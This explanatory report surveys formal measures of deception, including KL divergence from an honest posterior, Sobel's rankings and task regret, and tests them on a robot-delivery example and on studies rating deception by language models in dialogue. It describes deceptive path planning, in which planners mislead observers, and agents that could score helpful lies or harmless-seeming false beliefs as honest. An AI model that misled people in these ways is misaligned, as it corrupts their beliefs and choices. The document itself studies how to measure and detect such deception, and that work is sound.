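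Sobel's formula for the ratio test also works with exact zeros, as long as the alternative message leaves the truth possible. It compares the two beliefs only on states that the alternative has not ruled out. The hostile witness says "south" when the object is in the north. Both "south" and the alternative, "north", rule out east and west, so the test compares only north and south. The odds of north against south are 2 to 1 after "north" and 1 to 2 after "south", a shift of 1.39 in log-odds, so the answer counts as deceptive under the test.

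## KL divergence from the belief a truthful policy would produce

The fourth measure replaces the true state with a standard of conduct. It is the KL divergence from the honest posterior H, the belief that a truthful policy would have produced, to the induced posterior P:

D(H‖P) = Σ H(s) ln[H(s)/P(s)]

The score is zero if the observer ends up believing exactly what honest conduct would have led them to believe. A planner computes it in four steps:

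1. Choose a truthful policy, a rule for what an honest agent would do with the agent's evidence.
2. Simulate the observer's update after the act that this policy prescribes, which gives H.
3. Simulate the same observer's update after the act the agent is considering, which gives P.
4. Compute the divergence from H to P.

Suppose the truthful policy has the robot turn left on its way to bench A, which moves the worker's belief over benches A, B and C to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The robot is considering a right turn instead. The worker expects a right turn 5% of the time if the robot is going to A, 40% if it is going to B and 5% if it is going to C, so a right turn would move the belief to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the plain lie. The divergence is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.25 + 0.2 ln 2, or 0.94 nats.

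Both simulations have to use the same model of the observer. A worker who distrusts the robot would also discount an honest left turn, and the honest posterior has to reflect that.

A truthful policy that is partly random produces several honest posteriors. Suppose an honest robot turns left or goes straight with equal probability, and going straight leaves the worker's belief unchanged. Averaging the divergence over both honest acts gives an honest left turn a score of 0.07. Taking the smallest divergence instead gives it a score of zero, but then a robot with something to hide can also score zero by going straight every time.

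The table gives the scores of the test beliefs in nats, first in the order defined above and then with the two beliefs swapped.

| Belief | D(H‖P) | D(P‖H) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Spread doubt | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Silence | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Elimination | infinite | 0.37 |
| More than honest | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The divergence is larger for the plain lie than for spread doubt in both orders, and computing it doesn't require a list of the propositions that matter. Unlike the Brier score, it also stays the same if bench B has three trays that the worker considers equally likely under both beliefs.

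### No credit for better information

The "more than honest" belief gives the truth a probability of 0.9 and has a divergence of 0.31, while silence leaves that probability at 1/3 and has a divergence of 0.15. A planner that minimises the divergence would therefore choose silence over producing the "more than honest" belief. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't reward a planner for informing the worker better than the truthful policy would.

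The penalty arises because D(H‖P) is an average over states, weighted by the honest posterior. The quantity averaged, ln[H(s)/P(s)], is the drop in log accuracy if s is the true state. If the part is going to A, the "more than honest" belief has a drop of −0.41, which is an improvement. If it is going to B or C, the drop is 1.39. The honest posterior gives A a probability of 0.6, so the average is 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.31.

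The measure therefore scores a belief using only the information that a truthful policy would have revealed. If the robot knows nothing more, the penalty is fair, because the robot has made the worker more confident than the evidence warrants. But if the robot knows that the part is going to A, it has no reason to count a 40% chance that it is going elsewhere.

### Ruling out a state

Elimination has an infinite score because C has probability 0.2 in the honest posterior and zero in the induced one, even though C is false. Suppose the robot turns left, as the truthful policy requires, and then truthfully adds "not C". The worker's belief moves to (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is more accurate than the honest posterior, but the score is still infinite. A planner minimizing this score would therefore tell the plain lie rather than add this remark.

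Replacing the zero with a small number makes the score finite, but the score then depends on an arbitrary choice of number. If elimination leaves C with a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly, it scores 0.53. If it leaves C with one chance in a million, it scores 2.37, two and a half times the plain lie's score.

Swapping the two beliefs weights the states by the observer's induced belief instead. C then has no weight after elimination, and the score falls to 0.37, below those of the plain lie and spread doubt. But "more than honest" still scores worse than silence, and the score is now infinite whenever the observer still considers possible a state that the truthful policy would have ruled out. If the truthful policy includes saying "not C", every belief in the table except elimination scores infinity, so the measure does not distinguish a lie from silence.

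The honest posterior should also come first in principle, because it is the belief the observer should come to share. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes models of speakers who choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. In these models, an utterance is better the smaller the divergence from the speaker's belief to the listener's. The speaker's belief comes first because the listener should come to share it.

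### What a small divergence guarantees

The true state does not appear in the formula, so the agent need not know it. A robot with a smudged delivery label can work out what an honest robot would do with that label, then compare the belief this would produce in the observer with the belief its own behavior produces. An auditor who knows what the robot saw can do the same without learning where the part went. If the robot misreads the label and honestly announces the wrong bench, the score is zero, because a truthful robot with the same evidence would have announced the same bench.

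A small score also limits the change in every proposition at once. Pinsker's inequality, as Beiglböck and Zona (2025) state it in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation*, says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(2D). Their total variation is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one proposition, so

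largest change in any proposition ≤ √(D/2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a change of at most √0.01, or 0.1. For silence the limit is 0.27, and the probability of A changes by almost exactly that much. For the plain lie the limit is 0.68, and the largest change is 0.6, in the probability of B.

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because total variation distance can't be greater than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit of √(1 − e^(−D)), which stays below 1 for any finite D. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), this limit becomes the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats.

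A small divergence guarantees that the observer's belief is close to the one a truthful policy would produce, but a large divergence may reflect a change that hardly matters. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) notes that the total variation can be arbitrarily close to zero while the divergence is infinite. This happens if the observer rules out a state that they would have given a one-in-a-million chance under a truthful policy.

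Pinsker's inequality also bounds differences in probability, not ratios. Suppose a worker would think there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a machine was live if the agent were honest. An agent that lowers this to one in a trillion scores just under 0.02 nats, although it has in effect persuaded the worker that there is no danger.

The divergence depends on what the observer believed beforehand, unlike a shift in log-odds. Suppose the two workers started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 for A, and the robot announces "B" when the part is going to A. If the honest announcement would have been "A", the lie scores 1.76 nats for the first worker and 0.08 for the second. The planner therefore has to guess the observer's prior as well as how the observer interprets messages.

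### Choosing the truthful policy

The score depends heavily on step 1. The next table compares three policies: full disclosure, which makes the worker certain of A; the ordinary route, which leads to a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2); and the true but empty statement "the part is going to A, B or C", which leaves the prior unchanged.

| Induced belief | Full disclosure | Ordinary route | Empty statement |
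|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 2.30 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Spread doubt | 2.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Silence | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Elimination | 0.69 | infinite | infinite |
| Ordinary route | 0.51 | 0 | 0.14 |
| More than honest | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

If the truthful policy reveals the state, the divergence becomes the log score. Both failures then disappear, since no belief is more accurate than certainty in the truth, and the score is infinite only if the observer rules out the truth. Sobel defines "KL-deception" this way, so a message is deceptive exactly when some other message would have led the observer to assign the true state a higher probability. However, the agent must know the state, and the measure penalizes it for every secret it keeps.

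At the other extreme, a policy that requires only literal truth permits empty statements, so the measure penalizes clarity but not vagueness. Silence scores zero, the robot's ordinary route scores 0.14, and "more than honest" scores 0.93, nearly twice the score of the plain lie.

Sobel calls a strategy "honest" if every message is true and "completely honest" if every message is the whole truth. He applies these definitions to a standard model of cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing and the sender always wants the receiver to choose a somewhat higher number than is best for the receiver. Every equilibrium outcome can arise from true statements, with the sender naming only a range that contains the real number, but the sender does not always tell the whole truth in any equilibrium.

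A more promising standard is what an agent with no stake in the observer's conclusion would say. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a speaker who wants the listener to reach the truth but also to believe in a state the speaker prefers. Without the persuasive aim, the speaker cares only that the listener reaches the truth. A planner's truthful policy could be its own decision rule with that aim removed.

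An observer may still suspect a bias that isn't there. In the same model, a speaker who favours a false claim tends to offer weak evidence for it, because strong evidence would be false. A suspicious listener therefore discounts weak evidence and may even count it against the claim. If a robot honestly reports weak evidence for A, a suspicious worker may become less confident of A. The honest posterior is then less accurate than the prior, yet the robot scores zero.

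Having no stake is also different from wishing the observer well. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) simulated speakers who advised a listener choosing among three options. Speakers who aimed only at true beliefs picked true statements at random, regardless of the listener's options, and the listener had a 50% chance of choosing the best one. Speakers who aimed at good choices said false things more than half the time and raised that chance to 77%. But across the full range of options, the listener's average reward was lower with the resulting distorted beliefs (0.49) than after true statements (0.54). A planner that used the well-meaning speaker as its truthful policy would score its own helpful lies as honest.

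A good truthful policy may be vague if the agent is unsure. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who could not count the guests at a party. She is certain there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 the most likely number, and gives an 80% probability to the range from 60 to 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but doesn't convey which numbers she finds likely. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but rules out numbers she considers possible. "Around 70" conveys that 70 is the most likely number without ruling out 85.

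A rough calculation shows how the divergence from her belief to the listener's ranks these answers. Suppose the listener begins with an even prior from 40 to 100, and both people spread their probability evenly within the ranges below 60, from 60 to 80, and above 80. "Between 40 and 100" leaves a divergence of 0.44 nats. If "around 70" leads the listener to give the middle range 60% and the other two 20% each, the divergence is 0.09. For "between 60 and 80" it is infinite. The harsh penalty makes sense here because the speaker has ruled out values that she could not rule out herself.

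The vagueness of the truthful policy should therefore depend on the agent's evidence and available signals, not on what the agent wants the observer to believe. Someone also has to set the policy before the planner compares its options. Otherwise a robot could wait until it had something to hide and then adopt the empty statement as its truthful policy.

### Other divergences in work on deception

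A forum post credited on GreaterWrong to a writer called Mariven defines deception as information expected to widen the divergence between the listener's view and the speaker's. This compares the listener's belief with the speaker's instead of with the posterior an honest policy would produce. The measure takes the change from the listener's prior, so information that narrows the divergence counts in the speaker's favor and silence scores zero.

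Mariven describes a case in which this criterion goes wrong. A patient who knows no cardiology honestly reports heart symptoms to a cardiologist, expecting the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient does not consider likely. If both initially give the condition a 10% probability and the symptoms raise the cardiologist's estimate to 90%, the divergence from the patient's view rises from zero to 1.76 nats. The divergence from the honest posterior is zero, because the patient reported honestly. Mariven instead proposes asking whether the speaker expects the listener to be more surprised by the truth.

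Work on deceptive planning often measures the divergence between distributions of paths, which describe behaviour and not belief. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) plan the movements of a team that must divide itself among several goals while an adversary tries to guess the division. They first work out which paths the adversary would expect for each possible division. To exaggerate, the team maximises

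D(Γ‖Γ_true) − D(Γ‖Γ_decoy)

where Γ is the distribution of its actual paths and the other two are the distributions that the adversary expects for the true division and for a decoy. To create ambiguity, the team instead keeps its largest divergence from any of the expected distributions as small as possible.

The formula for exaggeration equals the expected log likelihood ratio in favour of the decoy. If the adversary updates by Bayes' rule using those expected paths, this is the average shift in log-odds from the truth to the decoy. A single path divergence can't be interpreted as a shift in belief. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side, and the worker considers the two sides equally likely whatever the destination. If an honest robot always passes on the left and this one always passes on the right, the path divergence is infinite, but the worker's belief about the destination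 is the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues tested their plans on 320 people, who watched parts of the paths, guessed the goals and rated their confidence. Both kinds of deception lowered a combined score for correctness and confidence, and exaggeration lowered it more. Warning people about the deception made no consistent difference. People also read the undisguised paths better when the goals were close to the starting point, even with the display mirrored. Those paths exactly matched the model's expected behaviour for each division, so path divergence alone would not have predicted the difference.

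Other planners use the observer's beliefs directly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) describes a framework in which the agent's reward depends on what the observer believes about the agent's goal. Kim and colleagues define each type of deception they consider by what the observer infers.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates the observer's inference, as steps 2 and 3 require, but uses KL divergence for other purposes. A buyer picks an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The buyer later has to buy one of the two at prices the seller has set. A naive buyer weighs how much they like each fruit against the distance to it. A more sophisticated buyer predicts what the seller will infer, and sometimes picks a nearby apple they do not want so that the seller will charge less for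 the orange.

The researchers measure the divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the buyer's choice, which shows how much the seller trusts that choice. They also measure the divergence between the buyer's actual policy and the one the seller assumes. Neither measure compares the seller's belief with the belief a truthful policy would produce. One could do so by treating the naive buyer's choice as the truthful policy, then comparing what the seller believes after the buyer chooses the apple with what the seller would have believed after the orange.

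### Repairs

The simplest repair counts the divergence only when the truth has become less probable than under the honest posterior. Another compares each belief with an even mixture of the two and averages the results, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A third is the expected drop in log accuracy, with the honest posterior as the baseline and r as the agent's own probabilities:

D(r‖P) − D(r‖H)

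The table assumes the agent knows that A is true.

| Belief | Only if the truth is less probable | Jensen–Shannon | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Spread doubt | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.79 |
| Silence | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Elimination | infinite | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| More than honest | 0 | 0.06 | −0.41 |

Counting the divergence only when the truth has lost probability removes the penalty for making the truth clearer. However, the divergence can still be infinite when the worker rules out a state, and the agent must know the true state. The score also jumps suddenly. If A is true, the belief (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) scores zero because A is no less probable than it should be, while (0.599, 0.391, 0.01) scores 0.47. A planner could therefore nearly double the worker's probability for B from its honest value without being penalized.

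The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, with a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. It gives the plain lie a higher score than spread doubt and can be computed without knowing the true state, but it still penalises "more than honest" more heavily than silence.

Belief misalignment, the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues use for dialogue, can be positive or negative, but calculating it requires the true values of the features. They warn that it may overstate deception when a listener overreacts to a minor cue and understate it when a listener resists persuasion. Comparing the listener's belief with the one a truthful policy would produce partly corrects the overstatement, because such a listener would also overreact to an honest message. The comparison does not help when a listener ignores the agent, because the listener's belief would be the same after a lie as after the truth.

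The expected drop fixes both problems. It can be negative, and it is infinite only if the observer rules out a state that the agent considers possible. If the smudged label leaves the robot's belief at (0.8, 0.2, 0), elimination scores −0.04, slightly better than honest conduct. If the agent's belief equals the honest posterior, D(r‖H) is zero and the formula reduces to D(H‖P). If the agent is certain of the truth, the plain lie and spread doubt again score the same.

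## Which bad decisions each measure predicts

Whether two false beliefs do equal harm depends on what the observer has to decide. The plain lie did more harm than spread doubt when a worker had to choose a bench, but not when a worker had to keep clear of a hot part.

Sobel ranks beliefs by their distance from the truth and by the losses they cause someone who acts on them, then asks for which decision-makers the two rankings agree. Economists already have results of this form for gambles. For example, one gamble "first-order stochastically dominates" another exactly when everyone who prefers more money to less would choose it over the other. Sobel wants an equivalent result for beliefs. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024) announces a later talk by him with the same aim.

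### Deception and damage

In his earlier paper, Sobel separates deception, which concerns what the receiver comes to believe, from damage, which concerns what happens as a result. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a better outcome.

Deception need not cause damage. Suppose a receiver has to guess a number between 0 and 1, considers every value equally likely, and guesses 0.5. The number is in fact 0.5. The sender could have revealed this but sent a message that left the receiver's belief unchanged. The message is deceptive by Sobel's definition, but it did no damage because the receiver would have guessed 0.5 anyway.

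Sobel judges damage by the outcome in the true state, not by what the receiver could reasonably have expected. To compare two beliefs for a family of decision-makers, he supposes each takes the act that looks best given the belief. One belief is more damaging than another for the family if no member does better with it and at least one does worse.

### Four nested rankings

Let P and Q be two beliefs the agent could induce. The table lists four of Sobel's definitions of when P is more deceptive than Q and, for each definition, the decision-makers for whom its ranking matches the damage. The last column shows how many pairs each definition can rank, out of the 15 formed from the five test beliefs and the honest posterior.

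| Kind of deception | P is worse than Q if | Matching decision-makers | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Q is on the straight line from P to certainty in the truth | everyone | 6 |
| Constrained | the truth is less probable and no false state is | those who back one state or take a safe option | 8 |
| Proportional | the odds of the truth are worse against some rival and better against none | those with one right act per state | 12 |
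| KL | the truth is less probable | those with logarithmic preferences | 14 |

The result for strong deception has a short proof. Suppose Q is a mixture of P, with weight p, and certainty in the true state A, with weight 1 − p. Let x be the best act under P and y the best act under Q, and let U be the decision-maker's payoff. Since y is at least as good as x under Q,

p × E[U(y) − U(x)] + (1 − p) × [U(A, y) − U(A, x)] ≥ 0

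where the expectation E is taken under P. But x is the best act under P, so the first term cannot be positive. The second term therefore cannot be negative, which means that y does at least as well as x in the true state. Nothing in the argument depends on what the decision-maker wants.

If Q is off that line, someone with the right preferences will do better under P. For example, the plain lie gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the honest posterior is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A worker has left a ladder in front of bench C. Moving it takes 3 minutes, and leaving it there will lose 20 minutes if the part comes to C, so it is worth moving if the probability of C is above 0.15. After honest conduct that probability is 0.2, so the worker moves the ladder and wastes 3 minutes, because the part is going to A. After the lie it is 0.1, so the worker leaves the ladder there and loses nothing.

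Constrained deception matches what Sobel calls linear preferences with an outside option. These decision-makers can back any state or take a safe payoff, and the reward for backing the right state may differ by state. Going from Q to P makes backing the true state look worse, makes backing no other state look worse, and doesn't change the safe payoff. So anyone who backs the true state under P would also back it under Q, and anyone who takes the safe payoff under P would, under Q, either take it again or back the true state, which pays more.

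The plain lie does not meet this definition because it lowers the worker's probability for C from 0.2 to 0.1. This can help the worker. Suppose that being at the right bench in time saves 10 minutes if the bench is A, 5 if it is B and 35 if it is C, while waiting for confirmation saves 6. After honest conduct, the expected savings from going to A, B and C are 6, 1 and 7 minutes, so the worker goes to C and saves nothing. After the lie, they are 1, 4 and 3.5 minutes, so the worker waits and saves 6.

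Sobel's slides also count any belief that rules out the truth as constrained deception, even if it lowers the probability of a false state. This doesn't fit the matching preferences. A worker certain of B would expect to save 5 minutes there, so they would wait and save 6, again more than honest conduct achieved. The slides contain several misprints, so this may also be a mistake.

Without the option of waiting, the lie no longer helps. The worker goes to B after the lie and to C after honest conduct, and saves nothing in either case. This is the setting of proportional deception, where each state has one right act and every other act earns no reward. Sobel calls such preferences state-specific. The decision-maker multiplies each state's probability by the reward for being right about it and picks the largest product, so only the ratios between probabilities matter, and the ratio test compares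 those same ratios. If the worker would go to A after the lie, the worker would also go there after honest conduct, because the odds then favour A more strongly over both B and C.

Elimination, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), can still help this worker. The expected savings become 5, 2.5 and 0, so the worker goes to A and saves 10 minutes, although the truth is less probable than after honest conduct. Only KL-deception counts elimination as worse.

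This measure suits decision-makers who have to divide something up. If a worker has 60 minutes to prepare three benches, and each doubling of the time spent at the right one is worth the same amount, the best plan is to divide the time in proportion to the probabilities. Bench A gets 36 minutes after honest conduct, 30 after elimination, 20 after silence, and 6 after either the plain lie or spread doubt, so conviction and confusion are equally harmful to this worker.

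The same reasoning applies to any proper scoring rule. Choosing which probabilities to report is a decision, and someone who wants a good score will report their actual belief, so their loss is the score of that belief. The Brier score therefore measures harm exactly for people whose losses are sums of squared errors, but they are a narrow group.

The four definitions are nested, so every case of strong deception is also constrained, every constrained case is proportional, and every proportional case is KL-deception. Strong deception moves belief straight away from the truth, which raises the probability of every false state by the same factor, so none falls. When the truth becomes less probable and no false state does, the odds of the truth fall against at least one rival and rise against none. Proportional cases are KL-deception because probabilities add up to one. With only two states,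 all four definitions are equivalent.

A definition that ranks more pairs is right for fewer kinds of decision-maker. Strong deception ranks only six of the 15 pairs because it gives no ranking when two people could disagree about which belief served them better. KL-deception ranks every pair except the plain lie and spread doubt, which tie, because people with logarithmic preferences never disagree about beliefs. A planner that does not know what the observer will decide can trust strong deception's rankings but will often get none, while KL-deception nearly always provides a ranking that may be wrong for that observer.

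### The test beliefs, step by step

Here is how each belief compares with the honest posterior. The comparison includes one extra belief, a "narrow lie" at (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which takes probability only from the truth.

| Belief | Strong | Constrained | Proportional | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spread doubt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Narrow lie | no | yes | yes | yes |
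| Plain lie | no | no | yes | yes |
| Elimination | no | no | no | yes |
| More than honest | no | no | no | no |

For strong deception, the honest posterior must be a mixture of the belief and certainty in A. Silence gives each state 1/3. A weight of 0.6 on that belief reduces each state to 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to A, which brings it to the required 0.6. Spread doubt gives each false state 0.45, so the weight is 0.2/0.45, or 4/9, and A comes to 0.044 + 0.556 = 0.6. For the plain lie, no single weight works, because lowering B from 0.8 to 0.2 requires a weight of 1/4 and raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 requires a weight of 2.

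The narrow lie fails for a similar reason, because B needs a weight of 2/7 and C needs a weight of 1. But it doesn't lower the observer's belief in any false state, so it is constrained deception. The plain lie does lower belief in a false state, so it meets only the last two definitions.

Strong deception means that nobody can gain in the true state, whatever they are deciding. It does not measure severity, so silence can be strongly deceptive even when an outright lie is not. The next table shows how many minutes three workers lose compared with honest conduct. Negative numbers are gains.

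| Belief | Choose a bench or wait | Move the ladder or not | Bench C saves the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread doubt | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain lie | 20 | −3 | −6 |
| Elimination | 9 | −3 | −6 |
| More than honest | 0 | −3 | −10 |

The first worker saves 20 minutes at the right bench, whichever bench that is, and 11 minutes by waiting. The third worker has the unequal savings described above and can also wait. Silence and spread doubt never help any of the workers, as the proof requires. The plain lie does the most damage in the table, but it leaves two of the three workers better off.

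### Accepting, buying more and guessing

Sobel considers a receiver who must accept or reject a proposal, and divides the states into those in which the receiver should accept and those in which they should reject. Rightly accepting gains W, wrongly accepting loses L, and rejecting yields zero. The receiver accepts if the total probability of the acceptable states is at least L/(W + L). Since W and L can take any positive values, this threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so any movement of the total in the wrong direction will harm a receiver with some values of W and L. Sobel calls this binary-action deception.

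Its result depends on the question. If the worker is deciding whether to clear the aisle that leads to A and B, the relevant total is 0.8 after honest conduct and 0.9 after the plain lie, which is an improvement. If the aisle leads to A and C, the total falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A belief that keeps some probability on the truth is constrained deception exactly when it is worse for at least one such question and better for none, because each false state has its own question of whether the true state is that one or any of the others.

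Suppose an observer will act on a false proposition if they give it a probability above some threshold, and the agent considers every threshold equally likely. The chance that the observer acts on the proposition then equals the probability they give it. If all mistakes are equally bad, a measure that sums over selected features, such as belief misalignment, is the expected number of wrong yes-or-no decisions.

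Some decisions are about how much to buy. The makers of POM Wonderful advertised that their pomegranate juice could prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called their evidence inadequate. Suppose the juice has no benefit, and honest evidence would have led a buyer to give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to no benefit, a small one and a large one. An advertisement leads the buyer to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) instead. The probability of the true state is still 0.6, so this isn't KL-deception, but the buyer will tend to buy more juice. It does count as deception under Sobel's monotone deception, which applies when states have an order and buyers want more in higher states. If the true state is the lowest one considered possible, any upward shift in belief counts, and if it is the highest, any downward shift does. If it is in between, only strong deception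 counts.

Zenith deception, the simplest of his versions, depends only on whether the observer considers the true state the most probable. It suits people who gain the same amount from any correct guess. By this standard, the plain lie and spread doubt are worse than honest conduct, but silence and elimination are not, because both leave A tied for most probable.

Sobel advises choosing the definition of deception to fit the decision being made. Volkswagen advertised diesel cars as clean when they had devices to cheat emissions tests, and buyers were deciding whether to buy one. The video company Machinima paid reviewers to show Xbox footage and asked them not to mention the payments. Its viewers were deciding which console to buy, so proportional deception is the appropriate definition. If the decision is unknown, strong deception is the conservative choice.

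### A measure that matches nobody's losses

The KL divergence from the honest posterior does not correspond to damage for any family of decision-makers. It rates "more than honest" as worse than the honest posterior, but by the proof above, everyone does at least as well with "more than honest" in the true state. This is because "more than honest" lies on the line from the honest posterior to certainty in A, since 0.25 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.75 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The divergence also penalises silence less than "more than honest", although silence can leave people worse off than honest conduct but never better off.

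What the divergence does measure is the extra loss that someone with logarithmic preferences would expect, judging by the honest evidence alone.

### Task regret

A planner could skip the beliefs and calculate the harm directly. In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues proposed measuring deception by the regret a listener incurs from the speaker's communication. Task regret is the version in which the reward covers what the listener wants from the task:

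task regret = (total expected reward from acting on the prior) − (total expected reward from acting on the beliefs held after each message)

Both rewards are calculated in the actual state of the world and summed over all steps of the interaction. The printed formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which would give a harmed listener a negative score. In the surrounding text, the speaker is deceptive if regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative, which requires the order given here.

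Given the prior belief, the worker who can choose a bench or wait would wait, saving 11 minutes. The plain lie reduces the saving to zero, so its task regret is 11. Task regret is zero for spread doubt, silence and elimination, because the worker still waits, and −9 for honest conduct. If regret were measured against the honest posterior instead, the three zero scores would each be 9, so the choice of baseline matters as much for harm as for belief.

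This measure is damage for a single, known decision-maker, so it doesn't require picking a family. It distinguishes conviction from confusion only when the difference matters to the task. But the planner must know the listener's rewards and predict what the listener will do. If the planner wrongly assumes that this worker cannot wait, it will expect spread doubt to lose the worker 20 minutes compared with honest conduct, as much as the plain lie would, when the true figure is 9.

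Useful lies also improve the planner's regret score. Telling the worker with the ladder that the part is going to B has a task regret of −3, which makes it altruistic. Abdulhai and colleagues ask whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter to their task. The ladder is an extreme example, because the probability of the truth falls to 0.1 while the worker's belief about C, the only thing the worker needed to know, improves. Task regret alone cannot show a problem here. The researchers' definition can if the reward includes the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, and they compared task, belief and combined versions with people's ratings.

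### False beliefs that do no harm

Under the FTC's guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect on that consumer, so a practice that causes a false belief but changes nothing else would not count. Sobel thinks this is sensible for an agency meant to protect consumers and promote efficient outcomes, but he leaves material effect out of his own definition and treats harm as a possible consequence of deception. Under his definition, a doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient can be deceiving the patient even if the patient is better off.

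*Truth and Deception* explains that under US securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it, but damages awarded at trial are typically tied to the loss the misstatement caused. Perjury law can also punish a false statement that deceived nobody.

The main reason for a planner to count harmless false beliefs is that it can seldom predict whether they will stay harmless. Someone may ask the worker with the ladder an hour later where the part went, or the worker may decide to meet the next delivery at bench B. A score based on the current task doesn't count either possibility. When the decision and the stakes are known, task regret is the better guide to how much harm a false belief will do, and the planner can use it to rank two misleading acts. Task regret is a poor test of whether an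 act misleads at all, because an agent that used it that way could leave people with any false belief it expected them not to act on.

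## How well the measures match people's judgments of deception

Task regret and the belief-based measures can disagree about the same message, so it matters which of them matches people's judgments. Some researchers have asked onlookers to rate how deceptive an exchange was and correlated the ratings with a measure. Others have recorded what people came to believe by asking them to guess a robot's goal or to state their confidence before and after talking to an AI.

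### Ratings of scripted exchanges

In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people exchanges between a house seller and a buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. A formal model determined what the speaker would disclose, and a language model put it into words. Each person rated the deceptiveness of ten random exchanges from each setting, 1,500 in all, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the exchanges by task regret, belief regret, and a combination of the two. Belief regret replaces the listener's task reward with the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. They also used three language models to judge the exchanges. The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings.

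| Setting | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 was the best of the three language models. Belief regret correlated more strongly with the ratings than task regret did in every setting, so these raters seem to have cared more about what the listener believed than about how much worse the listener did as a result. But judging by the squared correlation, belief regret accounts for 45% of the variation in ratings in housing and only 6% in nutrition.

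The combined score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose its weights by regression on people's ratings, and a fitted combination can't do worse than either of its parts on the data used to fit it. They report no test on ratings kept out of the fit.

One suggested explanation for the noisy nutrition ratings is that it was unclear how the patient would interpret the nutritionist. Raters may also have forgiven a nutritionist who misled a patient for the patient's own good, which no measure of belief can register.

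### Signed and unsigned change

The 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures on longer dialogues between language models. The tasks were a house showing, nutrition advice, an appeal for a charity, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, again from 1 to 5. The intervals below use the standard Fisher approximation and treat the 60 dialogues as independent.

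| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Unsigned belief change | 0.738 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Deception count | 0.672 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Falsehood count | 0.609 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Deception rating | 0.584 | 0.39 to 0.73 |

A judging language model supplies the last three. It marks each utterance as deceptive or not, marks it as false or not, or rates its deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment is the signed change in the listener's distance from the truth on a list of features. Unsigned belief change, which the researchers call deceptive regret, adds up every movement in the listener's beliefs, whatever its direction:

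(1/n) Σ |bᵢ(t) − bᵢ(t−1)|, summed over features i and utterances t

Unsigned change matches people's judgments of deception nearly as well as belief misalignment does, even though it ignores the truth. Let W be the total movement away from the truth in a dialogue and T the total movement toward it. Belief misalignment is (W − T)/n and unsigned change is (W + T)/n, so the two scores rise and fall together if dialogues differ mainly in W. That is likely in tasks where one side is trying to persuade the other, because a speaker who changes the listener's mind a lot has often done so by misleading them. Unsigned change should do much worse in a sample with more honest teachers.

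In the researchers' example of this, a seller truthfully describes a house to a buyer who starts out wrong about the garage and the basement and ends up right about everything. Belief misalignment is −0.67, near the honest end of its range. Unsigned change is 2, near the top of a range that runs from about 0 to 2.5. Only a third of that movement came from the buyer learning about the garage and the basement. The rest came from the buyer's estimated beliefs about the backyard and the quiet street, which flipped from right to wrong and back. Such flips don't affect belief misalignment, which depends only on the first and last beliefs, but they add to unsigned change. Some of belief misalignment's advantage may therefore come from its tolerance of noisy estimates.

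The comparison is also a little unfair to the 2024 study. The 2025 study attributes deceptive regret to it, but regret in the 2024 study could be positive or negative, so the correlation of 0.738 does not test the 2024 measure.

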